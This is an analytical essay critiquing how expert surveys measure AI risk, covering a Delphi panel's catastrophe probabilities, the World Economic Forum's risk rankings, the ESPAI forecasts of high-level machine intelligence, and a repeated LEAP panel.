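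The 24 risks come from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into categories. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, except on one question about their overall concerns. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. This makes sensible use of specialist knowledge, though specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

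### Three rounds in late 2025

The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October, the team showed panellists anonymous comments and histograms of the group's ratings, and invited them to revise their own ratings. It repeated this in November and then stopped. The number of rounds was fixed, and the team did not test the severity estimates for agreement.

Panellists also received summaries of the comments, which a language model had written. In the sample that Saeri and colleagues published, on the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary appears above 12 full comments, although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. At least one panellist quoted a sentence from the summary and argued with it. Summaries save time, but they also give one model a good deal of control over which arguments panellists notice.

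In later rounds, the team pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers. Panellists in a hurry could leave these unchanged, which would make opinions look more stable than they were. The histograms could have had the opposite effect, by leading panellists to move their answers towards the group's.

The paper doesn't compare the average or spread of the ratings from one round to the next, so it doesn't show how much they moved. The published comments show only that people reacted differently. One panellist raised a rating of how vulnerable education is from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other experts' comments, while another wrote "I stand by my prior estimates" about the severity of overreliance on AI. The team selected these excerpts as illustrations, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. The researchers have put their data online, and a round-by-round comparison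 would be a useful addition.

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The paper doesn't report whether those who left had given higher or lower estimates than those who stayed. It reports 34 to 163 raters per risk, the same range as the number of people who claimed expertise at the start. Either the results include answers from people who later left, or the range overstates how many gave a final rating.

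### From five levels of harm to a percentage

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The share a person gave to "catastrophic" is their probability of catastrophe, and the published figure is the mean across the people who rated that risk. The team also calculated an expected severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For example, someone who gives the five levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% has an expected severity of 3.45.

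Panellists gave their judgements under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short to avoid steering panellists, and acknowledges that they may have imagined very different policies.

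Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
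| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the panel's answers and recalculates the mean. They show how much the mean might vary with a different group of similar people. They don't mean that the true chance of catastrophe has a 95% probability of lying between 16.9% and 26.4%, because everyone on the panel could be wrong in the same direction.

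The ranking is also uncertain, because average severity for the five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 and the intervals for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks overlap almost completely. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different panel might have produced a count other than 18.

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates fell, but five risks stayed above 10%. Three of them are in the table, and the others are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental estimate comes from the smallest group of specialists in the study. The largest falls were for risks that started high, but Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether panellists thought those dangers were easier to reduce or the high estimates just had further to fall.

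Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%. That includes AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. The team left this risk out of its charts because panellists had found the question confusing, and one panellist gave a probability above 99.999% that it amounts to nothing. The 5% floor may partly reflect the form, since someone dividing 100 points among five boxes could easily put 5 in the last one just to avoid ruling it out.

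All the panellists could choose three top concerns from the full list, and their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity in its specialists' ratings.

Panellists agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. The team counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of panellists were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Panellists considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

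### A million deaths or $100 billion

Panellists may have had very different events in mind when they gave a probability of "catastrophe". The scale defines each level separately for ten kinds of harm, so a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or worldwide democratic collapse. If a million deaths and $100 billion in losses are equally bad, one death is as bad as a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

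The financial threshold for "catastrophic" losses caused the most trouble. The team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap above "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

The new threshold may still be too low if panellists add up losses over the whole period. Some panellists calculated that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed that amount, and another said the same of cyberattacks involving AI, so by their count catastrophe was already happening. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 salary for a year, that would count as a catastrophe even in a future that went well for most people.

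Most panellists can't have read the scale this way, or the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks would be far above 21%. But a minority could have raised the mean substantially. If 20 people out of 100 answered 90% because they were adding up ordinary losses, and the other 80 answered 4% because they were thinking of mass death, the mean would be about 21%, even though nobody gave an answer near that. The paper reports that panellists disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a separate estimate for deaths alone would have been useful.

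Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Elsewhere they give the level more weight, arguing that many risk-management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson compares the results with nuclear power and aviation, but those industries can base their estimates on accident records and component tests.

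It is also a mistake to combine the 24 estimates. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned against this because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The business-as-usual estimates would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 if the risks were independent, but a 21.5% chance if the others could only happen alongside a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. IDM nevertheless opened its report with a single danger, "an international catastrophe within five years". The panel considered such a disaster plausible but did not estimate the overall chance.

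### Checking the estimates in 2030

Saeri and colleagues asked for ratings on a scale and didn't write resolution criteria. Somebody would have to add them, preferably well before 2030, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence the choice of criteria. The table shows what each estimate would need.

| Risks | Could it be checked? | Criterion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams; AI security vulnerabilities | Yes, for financial losses | A named source of loss figures, a way to separate AI's share, and a decision on whether to add up five years of losses |
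| Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | Yes, for deaths and losses | Official findings that AI made an attack possible or much worse, and a rule for events that fit both categories |
| Misalignment; lack of robustness; multi-agent risks | Yes, after a clear accident | An investigation that identifies the technical cause of the deaths or losses |
| Inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort | Partly | An estimate of earnings without AI, and a decision on whether gains elsewhere cancel losses |
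| Environmental harm | Partly | A method for working out AI's share of the damage, including damage that appears after 2030 |
| Discrimination; unequal performance; toxic content; overreliance | Partly | Deaths or losses beyond those that would have occurred without AI |
| Loss of privacy; power centralization | Only with a new measure | A published index of surveillance or concentrated power, with a cut-off fixed in advance |
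| False information; disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality | Only by judgement | An independent panel to decide whether AI content caused a social or democratic collapse |
| Competitive dynamics; governance failure; lack of transparency | Only by judgement | A rule for blaming a background condition when a disaster also has a direct cause |
| Loss of human agency | Hardly | A definition of catastrophic loss that people could observe |
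| AI welfare | No | A new severity scale, because the existing one has no measure of harm to AI systems |

Fraud is probably the easiest risk to check because people already estimate its cost. Even so, the answer could depend entirely on whether an assessor adds up every AI-assisted scam, which could amount to a catastrophe, or looks for a single $100 billion event and finds none.

The estimates are also difficult to assess because an assessor would first have to decide which scenario, if either, came true. A business-as-usual estimate applies only if nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and somebody almost certainly will within five years. The other estimate requires "pragmatic" efforts, and people could disagree about whether the laws and company policies of 2030 qualify.

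Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 risks a probability of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%. These estimates add up to at least 2.1, so the panel expected an average of at least two of the 24 categories to reach the catastrophic level, whether or not the risks are linked. If none had done so by late 2030, the panel would look too pessimistic, but its estimates could still have been right if the disasters were closely linked.

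## How global risk rankings place AI

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 global risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Both ranks come from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). GRPS respondents give each risk a single severity score, whereas the 2026 Delphi panel gave probabilities. The survey's main result is the ranking of risks by average score.

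### From scores to ranks

The World Economic Forum sends the survey to its network of people in business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society. For the 2026 edition, it received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and responses from anyone who spent less than two minutes on the form. These are the "over 1,300 experts" mentioned in the report's summary, but only 1,105 of them rated the severity of any risk.

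Respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks, from inflation to biological weapons, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They rate each risk once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The organisers then rank the risks for each period by their simple average rating, from highest to lowest.

Every respondent's ratings count equally, whatever their field, and a banker may rate AI, ecosystem collapse and infectious disease within a few minutes. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), 48% of respondents worked in the private sector and 19% in academia. The ranking therefore reflects the worries of a broad group of leaders, many of whom probably have no special knowledge of AI.

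Respondents can also interpret "likely impact" in two ways. Suppose two respondents both believe there is a 1% chance that AI will kill a billion people within ten years. One rates how bad the disaster would be and answers 7. The other lowers the score because the disaster probably won't happen, and answers 3. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as a possible event that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources "if it occurs", which leaves unclear how much the score should reflect the event's probability. Respondents don't have to state a probability, so these two seem to disagree about AI even though they only interpreted the question differently.

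### How a small change moves a risk many places

When average scores are close together, a small change in one of them can move a risk many places in the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk in 30th place averages 3.80, the eight risks above it average between 3.82 and 3.89, and the risk in 21st place averages 3.95. If the 30th risk's average rose by 0.1, it would move up to 22nd place. With 1,105 respondents, this would happen if about 110 people raised their rating of that risk by one point. But if the top three risks averaged 5.60, 5.40 and 5.15, the same increase would leave the third in third place.

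The World Economic Forum's ranked list for 2026 gives the order of the risks but not their scores. The Forum also plots all 33 risks on a chart whose axes run from about 2.5 to 6. Even if the average scores were evenly spaced across that range, neighbouring risks would be only about 0.11 apart, and any that cluster must be closer than that.

A change of 0.1 could easily come from chance differences in who responded, even if nobody had changed their mind. In the 2025 edition, 780 people rated severity, compared with 1,105 in 2026. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two years' averages is √(1.5²/780 + 1.5²/1,105), or about 0.07. A change of 0.1 is less than one and a half times that. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the respondents as a random sample, which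 they aren't.

Which risk gets worse fastest can depend on whether we compare ranks or severity scores. In 2026, AI gains 25 places between the two-year list and the ten-year list, more than any other risk. But the World Economic Forum reports that biodiversity loss, which goes from 26th to 2nd, has the largest increase in severity score.

### AI in five editions

AI has been a separate item in the GRPS only since the 2024 edition. The table shows the item closest to AI in each of the last five editions.

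| Edition | When people answered | Risks on the list | Item that covers AI | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 37 | Adverse tech advances | Outside the top ten | 8th (for years five to ten) |
| 2023 | 7 September to 5 October 2022 | 32 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 32nd | 18th |
| 2024 | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | 34 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th | 6th |
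| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 33 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 33 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |

Concern about AI probably didn't collapse between the 2022 and 2023 editions and recover a year later, although the ten-year ranks suggest this when read as one series. The 2022 report used different horizons, and its 8th place was for a period five to ten years ahead, as Diplomatic Courier reported at the time. World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists the same result as a rank "over the next ten years", which makes it look more comparable with later editions than it is. The list also shrank from 37 risks to 32.

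Some of the jump from 18th to 6th may well be a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two rounds of answers. But the World Economic Forum also changed the list. It separated AI from "frontier technologies", which now covered fields such as quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. The old combined item had ranked 18th. In the 2024 edition, AI ranked 6th and the remaining frontier technologies ranked 24th. Splitting a mixed item into a more frightening part and a less frightening one could produce this pattern even if opinion had stayed the same.

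The organisers also removed three items about failures of governance, including the failure to mitigate climate change. All three had ranked above frontier technologies on the 2023 ten-year list, so removing them alone would have lifted that item from 18th to 15th. They added seven new risks, of which only critical change to Earth systems ranked above AI. If the organisers had given half of the 2024 respondents the old combined item, they could have measured how much of AI's jump came from the new list.

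The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) changed the list of risks again. It merged terrorism, unemployment and technological power concentration into other items, separated inequality from lack of economic opportunity, and added "online harms". AI fell from 29th to 31st on the two-year list that year. If respondents ranked online harms above AI, the addition of that item accounts for one of the two places lost. The only change for 2026 was to rename the item on cyberattacks, so the 2025 and 2026 editions are the easiest to compare.

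Between those two editions, AI rose one place at each horizon. The ten-year rise may have nothing to do with AI, because natural resource shortages fell from 4th in 2025 to 6th in 2026, which moved misinformation up to 4th and AI up to 5th. AI stayed directly below misinformation and above inequality.

In the three editions with a separate AI item, AI ranked 6th, 6th and 5th among ten-year risks, and 29th, 31st and 30th among two-year risks. The Forum's respondents have therefore changed little in how they rank AI against other risks since autumn 2023. Their absolute concern about AI could still have grown if they had become more worried about the other risks too.

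### Thirtieth and fifth in the same survey

In the 2026 result, respondents' ratings placed AI 30th for the period up to 2028, among the less severe risks, and 5th for the period up to 2036, among the most severe. The same people gave both sets of ratings within the same six weeks, so the gap between the ranks does not show a rise over a year. The change since the previous year was one place.

AI ranks 30th among global risks on the World Economic Forum's two-year horizon and fifth on its ten-year horizon. The Forum calls this "the largest rise in ranking over time", which readers could mistake for a change between reports. *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, says AI shows "the starkest trajectory, climbing from 30th in the two-year horizon to fifth". The article names both horizons correctly, but someone who skims the sentence could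 easily think that AI had climbed 25 places since the last report.

In the same ranking, geoeconomic confrontation (the use of trade, sanctions and investment as weapons) rose eight places on the two-year list. Armed conflict between states fell from 3rd to 5th on that list, and from 1st to 2nd on a separate list of the most likely crises for the year ahead. *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026), published by the Saudi newspaper Arab News, wrongly states that both risks climbed eight places in a year.

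Geoeconomic confrontation also shows why the difference between horizons isn't a trend. Respondents ranked it 1st at two years and 19th at ten, which doesn't mean it fell 18 places, just as AI's higher ranking at ten years doesn't mean it rose 25.

The gap for AI was 23 places in the 2024 edition and 25 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. Even before AI had its own item, respondents expected new technology to become more dangerous over time. BRINK News' *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* reports that in the 2023 edition, the severity score for frontier technologies was 35.9% higher at ten years than at two, the largest increase for any risk.

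### Why AI ranks so low at two years

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may have ranked 30th because respondents see its dangers as distant, or because they regard it as part of other, more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

Some evidence suggests that respondents see technological dangers as distant. Asked about the outlook for technological risks in general, 32% of respondents expected calm or stable conditions over the next two years, but only 18% did over the next ten.

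Overlap with other risks probably also lowers AI's rank. Misinformation and disinformation ranked 1st on the two-year list in 2024 and 2025 and 2nd in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *3 surprising findings in this year’s Global Risks Report* (2025) reports that respondents identified AI as a leading influence on the spread of misleading content. A respondent who is very worried about AI-generated propaganda can give misinformation a 7 and AI a 3. A single item covering AI and everything people do with it would presumably rank far above 30th.

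In the 2024 edition, AI's ranking depended on how the risk was labelled. Respondents could choose up to five of 20 possible crises for the coming year, and 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which put it second, after extreme weather. The same respondents placed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th for severity over two years.

By 2026, the organisers had changed this question so that respondents could choose only one crisis from the full list of 33. AI came 8th, with 4% of the choices, or roughly 50 people. AI could rank 8th for the next year and 30th for the next two because the first rank counts people's single choices, while the second averages everyone's ratings. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in the first list while barely changing its average rating. If 50 people rated AI at 7 and the other 1,055 gave it an average of 3.5,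 the overall average would be only about 3.7.

The 4% is a share of votes, like the 23% in the LEAP question about rapid progress. It doesn't mean respondents saw a 4% chance of an AI crisis in 2026.

The World Economic Forum, which organises the survey, seems to think respondents may be too relaxed. In the 2022 edition, it described the low long-term ranks of technological risks as "a possible blind spot". Three years later, it asked whether people were underestimating how soon AI would do harm, and warned against complacency. These concerns are reasonable, but the ranks can't confirm them, because a low rank could also be right.

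The 2026 respondents had finished by 22 September 2025, so the ranks can't show whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind. If the next report appears in January 2027, as the yearly schedule implies, the current answers will be almost 16 months old by then.

### Business rankings

The Forum runs a second survey for business leaders only, the Executive Opinion Survey. More than 11,000 executives in 116 economies took part in the latest round, which the Forum says ran from March to June 2025. Each executive chose five risks from a list of 34 as the biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. The list is similar to the one in the GRPS but adapted to individual countries.

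A risk's rank can differ greatly between the two surveys. In the 2025 edition, pollution ranked 6th on the GRPS two-year list but 18th among executives, even though the World Economic Forum ran both surveys and they covered the same two-year period. A business leader in Malta, where pollution was a top-three concern, may be thinking of local air and water, while a GRPS respondent is supposed to consider the whole world. Executives also name five threats, whereas GRPS respondents rate every risk. A risk that everyone considers the sixth most serious would therefore have a high average rating in the GRPS but receive no votes from executives.

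The insurers Allianz and AXA also publish yearly risk rankings. Their respondents, lists of risks and questions differ from the Forum's, so if AI ranked higher in one of them, that wouldn't show that its respondents think AI is more dangerous. A company's risk manager could rank AI near the top because it threatens the company's profits, without expecting it to cause a global disaster.

### Whether a ranking can be wrong

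Later events can't prove a rank right or wrong, and the World Economic Forum says in the preface to the 2026 report that it "does not offer predictions". But the Forum has sometimes treated ranks as predictions. In its review of 20 years of reports, it wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and other wars had "validated" respondents' concern about armed conflict.

COVID-19 was a global disaster by almost any definition, so a useful test of the rankings is how high they placed infectious disease before 2020.

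The review notes that avian influenza was already a concern when the first report appeared in 2006, but that report's ten-year outlook ended in 2016, well before COVID-19. The editions from 2010 to January 2020 are the relevant ones for judging whether the reports foresaw the pandemic, because their ten-year outlooks included 2020.

The review also places infectious diseases among the societal risks that ranked above average on the ten-year list over the 20 editions. This is weak evidence that the rankings warned of COVID-19. Five of the editions came out after it had spread around the world, when the danger of pandemics was already obvious. The average also doesn't show where infectious diseases ranked in any particular year before 2020, and both 3rd and 14th would count as above average on a list of about 30 risks.

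Even a full set of yearly ranks wouldn't settle how well respondents had judged a risk. Suppose infectious disease had ranked 10th in every edition from 2010 to 2020. A supporter could say that respondents had put it in the top third and were right to worry. A critic could say that they had considered nine other risks worse, and that a government following the list would have prepared for those first. Both would be describing the rank accurately. If respondents had instead given a 30% chance of a pandemic killing at least a million people by 2020, readers could compare that forecast with what happened.

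It would also be hard to decide which item an event should count toward. COVID-19 caused a recession and disrupted supply chains, and the current list has separate items for both. Someone who scored economic downturn high and infectious disease low might claim to have been half right. Similarly, if an AI system helped carry out a major cyberattack, respondents could say they had covered it under "cyber insecurity", which ranks 6th on the current two-year list.

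The rankings seem to follow events at least sometimes. According to the review, the bursting of asset bubbles ranked among the highest long-term risks during and just after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. After COVID-19, infectious disease moved down the two-year list, from 20th in the 2023 edition to 23rd in 2024 and 27th in both 2025 and 2026. Respondents may have had good reasons, such as better vaccines, or their memory of the pandemic may have faded.

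But it is also easy to attribute a change in rank to an event that came too late to cause it. The review suggests that armed conflict rose from 24th to 7th on the ten-year list in 2010–2011 partly because the Syrian civil war began in March 2011. If those are the years of the editions, this can't be right, because the reports come out in January and respondents answer months earlier. A new model or an accident can explain a change in AI's rank only if it happened before the survey closed.

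## How expert views of AI have moved since 2016

In 2016, the AI researchers who answered the ESPAI gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. Those who answered in December 2024 gave the same chance by 2042. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about fourteen months apart.

### The series of dates

AI Impacts has asked the same questions in every round, apart from small edits and some additions, so new wording can't explain the change. The table shows the 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour. Respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, and the 2022 and 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues.

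| When people answered | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 | About 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 38 (37 with the 2059 date) | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2016 date for full automation is approximate because the paper on that round gave it as about 120 years away.

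AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI result as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that year. When the team reanalyzed the 2022 answers for its 2023 paper, small code changes and better data cleaning moved the result to 2060. The 2060 figure is the better one to compare with 2047 because it reflects the later code.

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the passage of time. The other 19 reflect the forecast date moving earlier, by one year between 2016 and 2022, 13 between 2022 and 2023, and five between 2023 and 2024.

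A survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that opinion didn't swing back and forth between 2016 and 2022. They questioned researchers in late 2019 and got a 50% date of 2060. Their averaging rule gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, so the date had moved slightly later, if at all. The comparison isn't exact, because their definition also covered machines that could do "almost every" human task. Researchers the team first contacted in 2019 held similar views to the 2016 respondents. But forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, so researchers seem to have noticed faster progress on particular tasks without changing their minds about the long run.

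### How much opinion a 13-year jump represents

A 13-year change in the forecast date may reflect only a fairly modest change in probability. If the average curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, a small rise in everyone's probabilities moves that crossing many years earlier.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 results in several ways. With AI Impacts' own method, the average HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so it rises much more slowly after 2047 than before. A straight line between the 2047 and 2110 points would pass through about 56% in 2060. The real curve probably rises faster at first and then flattens, so its 2060 value is likely higher. The 2022 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, so the 13-year shift amounts to a rise of at least six percentage points in the chance of HLMI by that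 year, and perhaps twice as much.

The curve for full automation is flatter still. In Adamczewski's calculation, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published date is 2116) and 80% in 2843. Above the midpoint, it climbs by an average of one percentage point every 24 years. This may help explain why the full-automation date moved almost three decades later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the 48-year fall among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 surveys (*p* = 0.0052). The fall was probably real, but its size in years exaggerates how much beliefs changed.

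Adamczewski also found that opinion on full automation is polarised. Respondents' probabilities that it will happen by years such as 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average can therefore cross 50% decades earlier if a few people move from the low cluster to the high one, even if no one else changes their view.

The dates experts gave for a 10% chance and a 50% chance of a milestone didn't always move in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2023, the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved earlier, from 2029 to 2027. For full automation, Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave an earlier 50% date than those of 2016 but a later 10% date. The 2023 respondents were more confident that full automation would happen eventually, but less inclined to think it might happen soon.

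Adamczewski's preferred analysis would have changed the headline 50% date for the 2023 round to 2073. It combines the HLMI and full-automation answers and uses the median curve instead of the mean. He is very unsure that the median is better than the mean, but he makes a good case for including both questions, since he found that writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date. He applied this method only to the 2023 answers, so we can't tell from it whether a combined date would have jumped, although the HLMI and full-automation dates both did.

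### Explanations for the jump

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, the same year the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier. If authors at the four new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the average date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. The team compared NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample and found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion.

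The wider sample may have contributed a little to the jump in 2023, but it can't be the main cause. The largest demographic difference the team reported was 11 years, between people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and everyone else. Even a switch from a sample with no such people to one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years, and the real change in the mix must have been much smaller. In 2024, AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues as in 2023, and the date still came forward by another five years.

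New evidence is a more plausible explanation. The 2022 respondents answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the 2023 survey, researchers had also seen GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most of the 2023 respondents said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. They know this work well, though people may also remember recent advances more easily than old ones.

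AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same narrower tasks in both rounds, including folding laundry and writing a hit song. The 50% date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. This is much smaller than the 13-year shift partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left the dates much less room to fall. If respondents had given the same number of years as in 2022, every date would also have moved about fourteen months later. Relative to that baseline, they brought the tasks forward by more than two years on average.

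Publicity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because ChatGPT was both a technical advance and a media sensation. The timing gives this explanation some support. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and researchers could read about what it did. Yet the 2022 respondents gave nearly the same date as those of 2016. Perhaps many of them changed their estimates only after AI had become the main topic of conversation around them. But GPT-4 was also much better than GPT-3, so they could still have been responding to evidence.

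Researchers changed their forecast dates but barely changed their opinions about danger, a pattern that new evidence explains more easily than publicity does. Publicity would probably have changed their answers about danger too, since two widely reported open letters warned of the risks of AI in 2023. Yet the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both rounds, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Answers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, had also hardly changed since 2016. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI. Publicity could still have changed the dates alone, because using ChatGPT makes progress vivid but not catastrophe.

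The 2024 result also suggests that the earlier shift wasn't just a brief burst of excitement, because the forecast date didn't return to where it had been. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since AI was still constantly in the news in December 2024, so any excitement may not have faded.

AI Impacts might be able to separate the two explanations using a question it already asks, about which area of AI respondents have worked in longest. Language specialists already knew a lot about large language models in 2022, so they should have learned less from the publicity than, say, robotics researchers. If the robotics researchers' views moved much further, publicity would look more important. But this could also mean that they had finally caught up with the evidence, so it would be useful to ask respondents directly what changed their minds.

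### Risk estimates moved separately from dates

Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 did, but they didn't think it was more dangerous, and on one measure they were less worried. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents had moved away from both extremes. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2023, the same as in 2016.

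In the next round, the median for the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, but the means are a better guide to how much opinion moved. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% for the 1,489 people who answered any of the three extinction wordings in 2024. The 2,637 answers to the same wordings in 2023 have a combined mean of about 16.6% and a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the spread was similar in 2024, the standard error of the difference between the two means is √(24²/2,637 + 24²/1,489), or about 0.8 points. The rise of 1.6 points is twice that, so it is probably real, though small.

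Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who said that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%. The share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%, and concern about authoritarian control, dangerous groups and inequality stayed roughly level or fell slightly. A general increase in alarm about AI therefore doesn't explain the higher extinction estimates.

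Preferences about the pace of progress changed a little more. AI Impacts asks respondents which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

The total share who chose a "slower" option hardly changed, but the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

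Researchers may have moved much further since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Comparing this figure with the table doesn't show that support for slowing down rose from a third to a half, because the newer survey's question was about frontier AI in particular and included stopping as an option, and its respondents weren't an ESPAI sample.

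### The same people, nine months apart

Unlike the ESPAI, LEAP can show how many individuals changed their minds, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys the same people. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers to the same question in the first wave (summer 2025) and the eighth (20 April to 11 May 2026).

Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale to predict how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The statistician and writer Nate Silver devised the ten-level scale to rank technologies by their broad social impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of human beings.

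Panellists gave a probability to each level, and FRI used these to calculate each person's expected level, just as the Delphi team calculated expected severity.

A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both waves. The table shows the average expected level for each group and the figures for members of the public.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
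| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often rated as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" as most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

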